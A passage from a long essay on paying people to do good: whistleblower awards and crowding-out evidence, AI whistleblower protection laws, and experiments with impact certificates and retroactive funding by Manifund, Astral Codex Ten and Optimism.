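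Awards can also prevent wrongdoing, because managers who expect an employee to report them have more reason to behave. According to Chicago Booth, the accounting scholar Heemin Lee found that exposure to state reward laws made accounting fraud about 7 per cent less likely, and that the SEC programme had a similar effect. Lee's later work with Philip Berger found that companies that had faced no state law improved by up to 22 per cent on a score that uses a company's accounts to estimate the likelihood of fraud. The score is an indirect measure, since nobody can count undetected frauds. Spagnolo and Nyreröd survey the wider evidence in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* and call it "rather encouraging".

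Whistleblowers need some reward just to avoid a loss. In the suits that Dey and colleagues read, more than a third of employees said their company had fired them, and only 21 per cent reported no retaliation. Whistleblowers later had annual incomes about $6,500 lower than those of similar colleagues. The expected award was about $140,000, which would cover more than twenty years of that loss. However, Dey and colleagues estimated each person's income from the median income of their neighbourhood, so a whistleblower who lost half their salary but kept their house would appear to have lost nothing. The true loss may be much larger. An ordinary American employee earns $140,000 in about three years, while an engineer at a leading AI company earns it in about three months.

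### How payment could spoil the motive

Economists call it motivation crowding out when an offer of payment reduces people's willingness to do good for its own sake. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, explain how this could happen even among people who like money. In their model, people do good deeds because they care about the result, because they want the reward, and because they want others, or themselves, to think well of them. In simplified form, a person acts if

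I + mR + H > L

where I is the value they place on the good they do, R the reward, m how much they care about money, H the gain to their reputation or self-respect, and L what the deed costs them.

A larger R always increases the second term, but it can reduce H. If nobody pays for a deed, everyone can see that the person who does it is generous. Once someone pays, greedy people do it too, and onlookers can't tell them from the generous ones. Bénabou and Tirole show that the loss of honour can cancel part of the reward's effect, or outweigh it so that fewer people act.

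Suppose the researcher who discovers the faulty safety test would lose $500,000 by resigning, would give up $300,000 to do the right thing, and values a reputation for integrity at $250,000. The two motives outweigh the loss by only $50,000, so a small payment that made colleagues suspicious could keep the researcher silent.

| Payment | Value of doing right | Value of reputation | Total | Resigns? |
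|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $250,000 | $550,000 | Yes |
| $50,000 | $300,000 | $140,000 | $490,000 | No |
| $250,000 | $300,000 | None | $550,000 | Yes |

In the last row, which uses invented figures, the larger payment still produces good conduct even if it destroys the researcher's reputation for integrity. In this model, a funder who worries about crowding out should pay a lot or nothing. The funder could also pay in a way that damages reputation less, for instance by keeping the payment confidential.

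### Fines, blood and vaccines

The best-known experiment on the subject used fines. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began to fine parents 10 shekels, then about $3, for fetching their children late. Lateness increased, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary, *A Fine Is A Price*. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The usual explanation, described in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, is that the fine turned the teachers' extra time into something parents could buy.

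Parents may also have learned from such a small fine that nothing worse would happen to them. A French city later fined late parents too, but first consulted them and explained how lateness affected the staff. Its fines rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and families who were persistently late could lose their place. Lateness did not rise as it had in Haifa. The size of a charge and the reason given for it seem to matter as much as whether there is a charge.

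Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar pattern with rewards in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). They sent pairs of Israeli school students door to door to collect for charity. Unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels, compared with 154 for pairs offered a bonus worth 1 per cent of their collection and 219 for pairs offered 10 per cent. The smaller bonus came to less than half a dollar, shared between two people. One per cent of a $100 million fraud is $1 million, so the experiment is weak evidence against percentage awards for whistleblowers. It is a better argument against small cash tokens of thanks.

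Ariely, Bracha and Meier tested the part of the theory about reputation in *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009). Students alternately pressed two keys, and the more they pressed, the more the experimenters gave to a charity. Some students also earned money for themselves, and some had to tell the others afterwards what they had done. Among students who worked in private for a well-regarded charity, those who were paid pressed the keys much more than those who weren't. Students who had to report in public worked hard without pay, and paying them didn't make them work harder.

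If whistleblowers respond in the same way, payment will encourage confidential reports to a regulator more than public resignations, because a researcher who resigns and explains why in public already stands to gain a reputation. However, pressing keys for a few minutes demands far less than risking a career. A person taking that risk may care more about paying the mortgage than about what colleagues think of the reward.

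Blood donation gives evidence from outside the laboratory. In 1970 the British sociologist Richard Titmuss argued that paying donors would reduce both the supply and the quality of blood. Mellström and Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, invited 262 Swedish students to take the health examination for new donors. Among women, 52 per cent accepted without payment, 30 per cent when offered 50 kronor (about $7), and 53 per cent when they could give the payment to charity. The payment had no significant effect on men.

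Trials with actual donations, however, have mostly found that rewards increase blood donation. In *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (2013), Lacetera, Macis and Slonim reviewed field studies of 19 rewards, such as gift cards and time off work, and found that 18 increased donations. In their own trial in Ohio, offering a $5 gift card made a site's past donors 26 per cent more likely to return, while $10 and $15 cards made them 52 and 72 per cent more likely. Some of those people would otherwise have given blood at another site nearby, so the total supply of blood rose by less.

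In a Swedish trial during the Covid-19 pandemic, Campos-Mercade and colleagues offered some of 8,286 participants 200 kronor, about $24, to get a first vaccine dose within 30 days of becoming eligible (*Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, 2021). The offer raised the vaccination rate from 71.6 to 75.8 per cent, so it persuaded about one in seven of the people who would not otherwise have been vaccinated in time. But the payment also went to people who would have been vaccinated anyway, so each additional vaccination cost about 18 payments, or $430.

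Payment might still have done harm later, for instance by leading people to expect money for every dose. Schneider and colleagues looked for such effects in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* (2023) and found that people who had been offered payment were no less likely to get later doses without it, to trust the vaccine, or to see vaccination as a duty. This is the best evidence against the fear that paying people for one good deed makes them less willing to do the next one unpaid, though it concerns a single modest payment for something most people were already willing to do.

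These studies suggest that payment usually increases good conduct. It seems most likely to backfire when it is very small and public, and when people would otherwise have taken pride in acting for free. Paying a would-be blood donor $7 has little in common with rewarding a frightened employee with several hundred thousand dollars, and none of the experiments tests anything close to a resignation. Whistleblower awards therefore remain the better guide, and larger awards brought more reports.

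A promise of payment in ten years might do little damage to anyone's reputation, because onlookers will hardly suspect a researcher of resigning out of greed if the reward is far off and will probably never come. But a promise too doubtful to attract greedy people is also unlikely to sway an honest person who needs the money.

### Honours without money

A funder can avoid some of these problems by giving an honour with no cash attached. Jana Gallus tested this in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2017) on the German-language Wikipedia, whose volunteers often leave soon after they join. Gallus randomly chose which of about 4,000 promising newcomers would receive an award shown on a public page. The winners were about 20 per cent more likely to be active the following month, and some of the difference lasted for a year. They wrote under pseudonyms, so the award could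 hardly have helped their careers.

A much larger experiment with American school students had a worse result. In *The demotivating effect (and unintended message) of awards* (2021), Robinson, Gallus and colleagues divided 15,329 students among three groups. They told one group in advance that perfect attendance in the coming month would earn an award, and surprised another with an award for perfect attendance in a past month. The advance promise made no difference on average. The surprise award lowered attendance afterwards, apparently because students inferred from it that they had been attending more than their classmates and more than their teachers expected.

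The effects may have differed because recipients took the awards to mean different things. Wikipedia newcomers learned that experienced editors valued their work and wanted more of it, whereas the school students learned that they had already done more than enough. A safety researcher resigns in protest only once or twice in a career, so honouring a resignation can't do much to discourage another. But managers who share safety findings with competitors, or who delay releases until the tests are finished, have to keep doing it. Honouring one of them as a hero of caution could suggest that everyone else is free to be less careful.

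### What AI staff stand to lose

Employees of AI companies already receive large rewards that depend on their conduct. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put the median pay of an engineer at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year. Equity, meaning shares or similar claims on the company's value, makes up 44 to 57 per cent of that, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000. Employees receive the equity in stages, and while a company remains private they can usually sell only when it arranges a sale.

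In 2024 OpenAI asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving the company, to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. If he refused, he stood to lose nearly $2 million of equity that he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He refused, and OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about the risks of advanced AI.

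Equity gives employees a reason to move fast as well as to stay silent, because its value depends on the company's success. But the two incentives can differ greatly in size. Suppose an employee with $2 million in shares raises an alarm that delays a product and lowers the company's value by 1 per cent, so the employee loses $20,000. If the company could threaten to cancel the shares, the employee would stand to lose the full $2 million. Banning such threats would therefore remove most of this employee's incentive to keep quiet, at no cost to donors.

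### What the law offers

Existing law does only some of this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues criticise its high threshold, a danger of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed whom the law covers. The final version protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report to the authorities or to certain people within the company. The researcher with the faulty test would probably be protected if they told the state's attorney general, but not if they told a newspaper.

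A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if the company has broken no law. In June 2026 its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. An employee who proved retaliation could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay, with interest.

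Gitau and colleagues warn that courts might not count equity as pay. For the median Anthropic engineer, double back pay for one year would be about $1.1 million with equity, but only about $480,000 to $620,000 without it. They also want the law to forbid companies from imposing secrecy agreements that discourage reports, as the SEC already does for securities law. Even unenforceable agreements keep people quiet, because most employees don't know they can't be enforced. The bill also wouldn't cover testers at outside organisations who examine a company's models without being its contractors.

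Double back pay compensates people whose employers punish them, so an employee who reports a danger and keeps the job receives nothing. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* confirms that the bill offers no monetary awards for coming forward. AI staff can already seek an SEC award in some cases, such as when a company breaks securities law in marketing its technology or seeking investors, an example given in the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. If managers had told investors that the faulty test worked, the researcher might have a claim. Even at the lowest award rate, 10%, a $5 million penalty would yield enough to replace the $500,000 loss.

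Congress has come closest to an AI-specific award with the Stop Stealing our Chips Act. The bill would give people who report illegal exports, mainly of advanced chips to China, 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. The government would have to start investigating a credible report within 60 days and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to Senator Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), but the House had yet to approve it. IAPS's *Issue Brief* predicts that new fines will cover the programme's costs.

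Rewards paid from a share of fines can't cover most of the conduct that would help the AI transition. There is no fine to share if the dangerous act is legal or if the good conduct is a company's decision to share a safety technique. A warning that stops a release in time may also leave no offence to punish. In these cases, someone other than an offender has to fund the reward.

### What donors could add

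The proposal that donors replace half of what whistleblowers lose fits the evidence on crowding out fairly well. Colleagues can see that resigning still cost the researcher $250,000. Greed doesn't explain that well, so the researcher's reputation and the credibility of the warning should survive. If the same resignation earned a $10 million prize, the company's lawyers could easily argue that the researcher did it for the money.

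Such an offer might also cost donors less than it seems. They would have owed Kokotajlo almost $1 million if OpenAI had taken his equity, but probably nothing once it backed down. If employees know that donors will cover half the loss, they have less reason to fear a threat to take their equity, and the company has less reason to make one. But donors would sometimes pay people who would have spoken up anyway, as Sweden did with most of its vaccination payments, and Kokotajlo was evidently willing to risk all of his equity. The offer makes a difference only for colleagues who would accept a loss of $1 million but not $2 million, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

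The same proposal includes an annual integrity prize of perhaps $100,000 for someone in AI who has made a personal sacrifice to remain honest. Judges with records of integrity would choose the winner after investigators had checked the story. The sum is too small to tempt anyone who has millions in equity, so the prize's effect would have to come from the honour. The judges could also reward less dramatic acts than resigning, such as refusing to sign off on an unfinished test. If they explained each time that they expected the same of anyone in that position, they might avoid the mistake of the school attendance awards.

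## How do impact certificates turn a later reward into money now?

A researcher who resigns over a faulty safety test still has to pay next month's rent, and a reward due in ten years won't help with that. But the researcher could get cash now by selling an investor an impact certificate, which is a tradable claim on the credit for a piece of charitable work and therefore on any later reward for it. If a retroactive funder, someone who pays for good results after the fact, later decides that the work was valuable, the funder buys the certificate from whoever holds it then.

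The sale passes the wait and the risk to someone better able to bear them, but it doesn't strengthen a weak promise. The foundation's $10 million pledge in the earlier example was worth $1.05 million before accounting for the delay. An investor who wants to earn 20 per cent a year would pay about $170,000 for it, far less than the $500,000 the researcher loses by resigning. The same investor would pay about $2.8 million for a claim on the funded prize that pays out after two years.

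### The first certificates

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed impact certificates in *Certificates of impact* (2014). Anyone who does something good can issue a certificate for it. Users of the system agree to treat owning the certificate as equivalent to doing the deed, so a donor who would spend $100 to make something happen should also be willing to pay $100 for the certificate once someone else has done it. Investors could finance a malaria vaccine and, if it worked, sell the certificate to a philanthropist. Each buyer still has to judge what a deed is worth, as with a grant, and Christiano did not expect certificates to change that.

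In 2015 Christiano and Katja Grace tried buying certificates in a project called the Impact Purchase. Its *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) lists two purchases from eight submissions. The pair paid $600 for half the credit for a blog post on whether donation matching works, and $400 for 3 per cent of the credit for organising parties to mark the end of a long online Harry Potter story. Oliver Habryka, now of Lightcone Infrastructure, organised the parties.

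Ben Kuhn, who wrote the blog post, thought the buyers had really paid for an incentive for him to do more work of the same kind. He expected few readers to give them half the praise for the post. In his view, recording who owned the credit mattered mainly because it stopped him from selling it twice. He also noted that the buyers had paid almost double what the same amount of good would have cost through charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The incentive would disappear, he wrote, if they stopped buying and nobody replaced them.

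The prices were rough estimates. In the second round, *Impact Purchase* valued the first six months of an effective altruism group in Melbourne at $70,000, or one dollar for each dollar of donations that Christiano and Grace thought the group had prompted. In the next round, they bought another small share at a price that valued the same six months at $119,000, while an outside buyer paid a price that valued them at $50,000. By December, they had spent only half of the $10,000 planned for the year and were getting few new applicants, according to *Final Round of the Impact Purchase* (2015).

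The Impact Purchase also left out investors. Christiano and Grace (2015) explain in *Projections vs. Evaluations* that they bought certificates only for finished work, and they accept that somebody else still had to fund the work at the start. Their sellers could afford to write a blog post or run a club unpaid.

### From proposal to payout

Later markets were designed to fill that gap. Manifund's *Impact certificates* describes the process on its platform, using the example of a team that wants to build a pandemic forecasting model.

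The team posts a proposal and asks for at least $5,000. Investors bid in an auction, each offering a sum and naming a value for the whole project. Manifund accepts bids from the highest valuation downwards until it has sold all the shares, and every successful bidder pays the lowest successful price. If the bids don't add up to $5,000, nobody pays and the project doesn't go ahead. In the example, an investor called Ivan offers $3,000 at a valuation of $6,000, which buys half of the certificate, and others contribute the rest.

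The team does the work, and investors can trade their shares in the meantime. Three months later, the model correctly predicts the course of a pandemic and helps hospitals prepare. A foundation judges this result worth $18,000 and offers to buy all the shares at that valuation. If the other investors put in exactly $2,000 and the team kept the remaining sixth, the money is divided as follows.

| Holder | Paid at the start | Share | Received from the foundation |
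|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan | $3,000 | 50% | $9,000 |
| Other investors | $2,000 | 33% | $6,000 |
| The team | Nothing | 17% | $3,000 |

Ivan has made $6,000, but for legal reasons Manifund lets investors use their profits only for donations to charity. This removes most of the appeal for ordinary investors and leaves people who want more money to give away.

In *Impact Markets* (2022), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander surveys the choices that a market's designer must make. He prefers certificates divided into shares, so that no single investor has to finance a whole project. He also prefers sales that take effect only if enough people join in, because investors might otherwise put $400,000 into a medicine factory that costs $500,000 and get nothing for it.

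It is less obvious what the shares should represent. If a biologist cures malaria and sells all the credit to an investor, Harvard still won't make the investor head of its biology department. Alexander therefore considers selling only the credit for having funded the work, or letting the team keep a fixed part of the credit that it can't sell. A lawyer told him that certificates are unregistered securities, that he could legally sell them in the United States to people who earn more than about $200,000 a year, and that buying them would never be tax-deductible. One reader, who pays tax at about 50 per cent, pointed out in comments collected by Astral Codex Ten that the deduction for an ordinary donation nearly doubles the money he can give.

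### What should an investor pay?

The most an investor should pay for a certificate is

P = q × E ÷ (1 + r)^n

where q is the chance that a funder eventually buys it, E is the price the investor expects in that case, and r and n are the yearly discount rate and the wait in years, as in the earlier formula. Suppose investors give the pandemic model a 40 per cent chance of working, expect $18,000 if it does, want 20 per cent a year and must wait one year. If they are certain that the foundation will buy a successful model, the certificate is worth $6,000 to them, and the team can raise its $5,000 and keep a sixth. If they think there is only an 80 per cent chance that the foundation will keep its word, the certificate is worth $4,800. The team then can't raise $5,000 even by selling everything.

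So a little more than a one in six chance that the funder will back out is enough to stop this project, even though nobody thinks any worse of the team. Every other project that depends on the same funder loses value at the same time. Planning to sell early doesn't protect investors, because the next buyer has the same doubts. Once a few auctions have failed, good teams have little reason to post proposals, and investors find fewer projects worth backing.

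An honest funder can cause this too. Alexander imagines a foundation whose new chief executive is more cautious, or one that loses interest in tropical diseases after investors have paid for a malaria project. Setting money aside helps, but if the pot holds $1 million and investors put $10 million into projects, they will get back ten cents on the dollar on average, however good the projects are. The best protection is to have many independent buyers with plenty of money, as the stock market does. Alexander doubts that a small charitable community whose donors largely agree with one another could provide that.

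Investors also have to guess what price the funder will pay. A funder can announce a fixed rate, such as $1,000 for each life saved, but that works only where someone can count the results. For research, Alexander suggests a looser scale that compares new work with known examples. One of his reviewers suggested that funders publish what they would have paid for each grant on a long list of old ones. An AI safety funder could do this now with a few hundred existing papers.

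Even a perfectly reliable funder doesn't benefit from an investor who knows nothing that the funder doesn't. Impact Markets' *Chaining Retroactive Funders*, an essay from a team that tried to build such a market, compares two projects that each cost $1 million and take a year. The first comes from a charity that has succeeded ten times out of ten. The funder gives it a 99 per cent chance of succeeding again, so it would pay only about $10,000 extra to wait for the result. An investor wants at least $100,000 for tying up $1 million, so the funder should make a grant instead.

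The second project comes from a team with no track record. The funder thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of success and would pay up to $10 million if it succeeds. An investor who knows the team puts the chance at 20 per cent, and so expects a $1 million investment to return $2 million on average. Certificates are therefore most useful for people whom large funders don't know, such as a good researcher in a country where no grantmaker has contacts.

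This works only if the reward comes soon enough for investors. Impact Markets calculates that an investor who expects to make ten times their money, but could earn 30 per cent a year elsewhere, should wait no longer than eight or nine years. At 10 per cent a year, the limit would be about 24 years. During an AI boom, investors may expect very high returns from AI companies, so it will be hard to interest them in a promise to pay after the transition.

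### Funders who buy from one another

Impact Markets proposes to shorten the wait with a chain of retroactive funders. A later funder commits to buying certificates from earlier ones it trusts if it becomes rich enough. In the essay's example, a group of companies trying to grow meat from cells needs research it can't yet afford, so the companies promise to buy the credit for it after they sell shares to the public. Another funder can then pay the researchers sooner and expect to sell to the companies.

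For AI safety, the last purchase of a certificate could come a year after AGI arrives, if humanity has survived. The table works backwards from a final funder who would pay $1 million for a piece of research at that point, assumed to be ten years from now. The probabilities are invented, and everyone is assumed to want a return of 10 per cent a year.

| Buyer | When it buys | Chance of selling to the next buyer | Most it should pay |
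|---|---|---|---|
| Final funder | Year 10 | Does not resell | $1,000,000 |
| Second funder | Year 6 | 50% | $342,000 |
| First funder | Year 2 | 60% | $140,000 |
| Investor | Now | 50% | $58,000 |

The researcher gets $58,000 to start work. A single investor who was willing to hold the certificate for ten years, with the same 15 per cent overall chance of success, would pay the same amount. The chain creates no extra value, but nobody in it has to wait longer than four years, which could attract investors who would never consider waiting ten.

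Earlier prices also depend on how likely the last sale is. If the second funder's chance of selling falls from 50 to 25 per cent, every earlier price halves and the researcher is offered $29,000. A funder who cares about the research for its own sake can prevent this by buying regardless of whether it can resell. Impact Markets therefore draws no sharp line between investors and funders, who differ only in how much they care about profit.

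Each later price must also make up for certificates that have become worthless. The essay suggests that if a fifth of the projects fail between two purchases, the later funder might pay 120 per cent of the earlier price. But the earlier funder would need 125 per cent to break even, before any interest.

### Who keeps the gain?

When Manifund announced a new market in 2024, a commenter objected with the example of Alice, who needs $1 for a project that will certainly do $10 worth of good. A grantmaker who gives her the dollar has $9 left for other projects. If an investor supplies the dollar and the funder later buys the certificate for the full value of the good done, the funder spends $10 on the same result, which is no better than spending the money elsewhere.

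The funders in that market had agreed on a rule that avoids this. If a project succeeded, they would pay the grant they would have made beforehand, divided by the project's chance of success. For a conference that deserved a $20,000 grant and had a 50% chance of going well, they would pay $40,000 if it went well. On average this costs them the same as making grants, since two $20,000 grants would also produce one good conference. Under this rule Alice's investor gets back $1, so no investor will fund her and she needs an ordinary grant.

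The commenter then found a case where the rule goes wrong. Bob's project costs $10, and the funder gives it a 1 per cent chance of doing $100 worth of good. An investor who thinks the odds are much better pays for it, and it succeeds. The rule divides $10 by 1 per cent to give a price of $1,000, ten times what the result is worth. The funder has to stop at $100, which leaves it no surplus. But it would never have given Bob a grant, so it is no worse off than it would have been without the market.

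A good investor can also save the funder money. In one of Alexander's examples, malaria projects cost $1 million each and a quarter succeed. A foundation that chooses projects itself spends $4 million per success. An investor who picks winners half the time spends $2 million. Any price between $2 million and $4 million for a successful project's certificate benefits both.

Projects that everyone can see are good remain a problem. If such a project sells its shares at cost, the gain goes to whichever investor buys first. If it auctions them, the gain goes to the founders. Alexander mentions an AI safety researcher whose work large foundations might value at $10 million a year, but who earns an ordinary engineer's salary. With a thriving market, funders might have to pay more than ten times as much for the same work. He considers a fix, which he calls a hack, that makes investors compete over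 how small a share they will accept. If one investor offers $1 million for 21 per cent of a project that turns out to be worth $5 million, the funder pays that investor $1.05 million, and the founders keep the other 79 per cent, which is honorary and can't be sold.

The lost surplus matters more when the funder is short of money. A malaria charity could have spent the extra $9 on more bed nets. An AI safety funder with more money than good projects loses less by overpaying, and high pay might attract people who would otherwise work for AI companies.

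### Would the work have happened anyway?

*What happened to impact markets?* (2026), by Austin Chen of Manifund, reviews Manifund's experiments. One reader replied that most of the work these markets fund would have happened anyway. A commenter had raised the same point about the Impact Purchase in 2015, asking why it shouldn't pay 10 per cent of what each project is worth if it makes the project only 10 per cent more likely.

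Suppose a funder buys ten projects worth $10,000 each, nine of which would have happened anyway. At full price, it spends $100,000 to get one extra project worth $10,000. Paying $1,000 per project would let it break even, but that may be too little to make the extra project possible. Christiano guessed in 2014 that a lot of good that could be done cheaply wasn't being done because there was no reward for it, and that finding it was worth some unnecessary payments.

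Certificates seem to have an advantage over prizes here, because investors pay before the work begins, so a team that can't start without $5,000 can get it from them. However, investors make just as much from a project that would have gone ahead anyway, and take less risk, so they have no reason to look for the teams that most need their money. The funder does have a reason, but by the time it buys the certificates, it can only ask people to remember what they would have done without the investment.

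Chen's reader suggested three compromises, all of which Chen found reasonable. A market could cover a narrow group, such as the graduates of one training programme, though Chen thinks it would then start to resemble a prize. A funder could give its most successful grantees extra money to spend as they like. It could also pay generously for work people finished before applying.

### The forecasting mini-grants

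In March 2023 Alexander and the prediction market company Manifold Markets opened a small impact market for projects that improve forecasting. They promised to spend at least $20,000 on certificates about six months later. Investors had little assurance of payment beyond what Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* called a good reputation for paying. Soon after, an anonymous donor offered another $20,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Update*.

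Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* (2023) reports that five judges then valued each project, and Alexander offered to buy at the median valuation. Only one project made money for its investors at those prices. Alexander and Chen then raised their offers for two others they especially liked, bringing the total offered to about $31,000.

| Project | Invested | Returned to those investors |
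|---|---|---|
| Classes on rationality and effective altruism | $300 | $7,500 |
| A student forecasting tournament (largest investor only) | $3,306 | $6,072 |
| A calculator for sizing bets | $4,000 | $6,900 |
| A study of long-term forecasts | $3,000 | $2,000 |

Some of the $31,000 went to founders who had kept shares, so investors overall lost at least 6 per cent. Without the two raised offers, they would have lost at least 36 per cent. Alexander had warned them that he would spend between $20,000 and $40,000, yet they paid prices that valued the projects at $45,000 in total. Some of them may have intended their payments as donations.

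Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10 and was most disappointed by what investors had chosen. Their largest stake, $8,000, went to subsidising bets on an existing prediction market, which the judges hadn't much wanted. Chen, who gave the trial 6 out of 10, replied that a relative of the founder had supplied $7,400 of that. Excluding that project, investors spent about $26,000 on work that the judges valued at $21,000 to $31,000. Nobody invested in a news site built around forecasts, because its founder had valued it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000.

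The judges also had trouble with unfinished projects. One aimed to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India. Four judges gave it low values and the fifth gave it $50,000, so the median was $1,000, whereas the average would have been more than $10,000. Alexander let its backers choose between $1,000 immediately and a chance to sell later for up to $10,000. The most profitable project, the classes, had attracted 60 students instead of the expected ten, but it was too early to know whether any of them would do something useful with what they learned.

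Readers pointed out that a six-month deadline pushes investors towards work that looks good within six months. Research meant to prevent a disaster ten years away would have done badly in this trial, however good it was. Readers also thought investors were mostly guessing what Alexander and his friends would like. Alexander agreed that a real market would need many buyers, so that investors could back anything somebody would value.

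### Too few investors, and too few buyers

Manifund ran three more experiments over the following months, and its review of early 2024 describes investor interest in all of them as disappointing. In the first, it paid $16,000 to 12 projects that helped the Manifold community. Sellers refused its monthly offers until the final round because they expected their projects to become more valuable. The best projects had received no investment, and Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well. The second experiment, an essay contest about China, attracted no investors.

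The largest trial was part of Alexander's 2024 grants round. He gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects and invited the rejected applicants to sell certificates. Five funders, who together normally gave away $5 million to $33 million a year, agreed to consider buying certificates from successful projects in 2025. This was the closest anyone had come to the many rich buyers Alexander wanted. Even so, investors funded only 12 projects, putting in about $50,000 at a combined valuation of about $200,000.

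Part of that money was given to the investors. When the market attracted little attention, Manifund recruited 24 volunteers and gave them $500 each to invest, plus an extra $5,000 for one whose comments had impressed a donor. They helped invest about $17,000. Most enjoyed it, but some found the auctions extremely confusing and some disliked being told to seek a profit.

The low turnout may have had causes other than distrust of the funders. Alexander had already taken the most obviously good projects, and the funders' criteria were vague. For investors to break even, the funders would have had to value the 12 projects at about $200,000 in 2025. Chen's history of Manifund doesn't mention whether the funders bought any.

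Other organisers couldn't find buyers. Impact Markets had developed its ideas with a grant through FTX's Future Fund, and its search for retroactive funders failed after FTX collapsed. Drescher (2023), who co-founded a successor called AI Safety Impact Markets, reported in *The Retroactive Funding Landscape* that it was instead asking donors to register how much they planned to give, so that the total could motivate experts to share what they knew about small projects. Investors couldn't yet make a profit there. Drescher's survey did include some buyers that were paying, such as Optimism, a cryptocurrency foundation that rewarded work useful to its own network.

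### Companies instead of certificates

In 2026 Chen proposed a session on the future of impact markets at a conference that Christiano, Alexander and Habryka attended, but nobody signed up. Manifund had hoped that small trials would show that the idea worked, but Chen writes in *What happened to impact markets* that at a small scale "the whole endeavor isn't really worth the complication". People who are good at picking projects are rare, and organising a market takes nearly as much effort for $50,000 as for a far larger sum.

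Chen still thinks impact markets are the best system anyone knows of for coordinating charity on a large scale. Markets already direct trillions of dollars and tens of thousands of people in the technology industry, and he expects AI wealth to bring much larger sums into charity. Language models may also make it cheaper to put a price on unusual projects. He suggests that the final payer could be God or a superintelligent AI that shares human values.

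For now, Manifund is demonstrating the idea with imaginary money. Its *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) looks back at Timaeus, a research group that raised roughly $600,000 in 2023, including $143,000 from Manifund's grantmakers. In 2026 Timaeus merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits Timaeus with a fifth of that, or $32 million, and calculates that early donors would have made 53 times their money. Manifund's own stake would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million in total that it had spent on this kind of grantmaking.

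The calculation treats a grant for future work as payment for past results. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million to spend on research, and an early donor who took a share would have left less for that research. Crediting Timaeus with a fifth is also a guess, and crediting it with a tenth would halve the return. The example does show that Manifund's grantmakers spotted a team that a much larger funder later wanted to support. A reader suggested a simpler way to reward early backers like them. If a small donor gives a group $50,000 and a large foundation later gives it $500,000, the group could repay the small donor's $50,000 out of the larger grant. Small donors would then have a reason to back a group early when they expect a foundation to follow. At present, they have a reason to hold back and let the foundation pay.

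Chen also suggests doing without certificates. The founder of a charitable project could set up an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation, which is a company with a stated social purpose. Early backers would buy shares. If the work turned out well, a large foundation could pay the company a prize, or buy new shares at a higher price and let the early backers sell theirs. Courts already know how to settle disputes about shares, and investors could keep their profits.

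This would suit a team that expects to produce useful work for years, such as one developing a device to verify how data centres use their chips. But much of the best AI safety work now happens inside nonprofits, which can't sell shares, and Chen wants to keep developing impact markets partly to help them. A company would also do little for the researcher who resigns over a faulty test. Selling shares before resigning might alert the employer, and afterwards the company could offer investors only a claim on the foundation's promise.

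## What happened when Optimism funded public goods retroactively?

The impact markets that Manifund and others ran never had a rich buyer committed to paying year after year. Optimism, a network that carries out transactions for users of the Ethereum blockchain more cheaply than Ethereum itself does, looked like such a buyer. People can sell its token, OP, or use it to vote on how the network runs. Optimism set aside a fifth of its tokens, about 859 million OP, to reward people whose work had already proved useful. By August 2026, it had committed less than a tenth of that reserve, and the rewards had stopped.

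### Judging work after it is done

Jinglan Wang and colleagues published the plan in July 2021 with Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, according to the EA Forum. Buterin mainly argued that people can agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful. A funder who pays afterward doesn't have to guess whether a team will finish its software or whether anyone will use it. But the funder still has to estimate how much of the benefit would have happened without the team.

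The plan also tried to give public goods an equivalent of the sale of a successful start-up, which pays its founders and early backers. Matuschak's *Retroactive public goods funding* describes a version in which a well-funded body, called a results oracle, decides which projects were useful and pays for them. Projects can issue tokens, which work much like impact certificates. Suppose the oracle offers $10 for each of a team's 1,000 tokens. Nobody will sell for less, so $10 becomes the minimum price. An investor who expects the oracle to raise its offer to $15 might pay the team $12 for a token today, and the team can spend that money at once. The oracle can reward the same project again by raising its offer, and other funders can add to the offer.

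P2P Foundation's *Optimism* reproduces a later text in which Buterin favours many judges over a few experts, partly because he worries about insider trading. A judge who knew a reward was coming could buy the project's tokens the day before.

In the rounds that followed, Optimism paid projects directly in OP after a vote. Builders therefore had to finance their work until then, or find someone else to. The guiding principle was "impact = profit": people should get as much value out of Optimism as they put in. If a free tool was worth $100,000 to the network and its makers had earned $40,000 from it, the reward should be $60,000.

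### Voting on hundreds of projects

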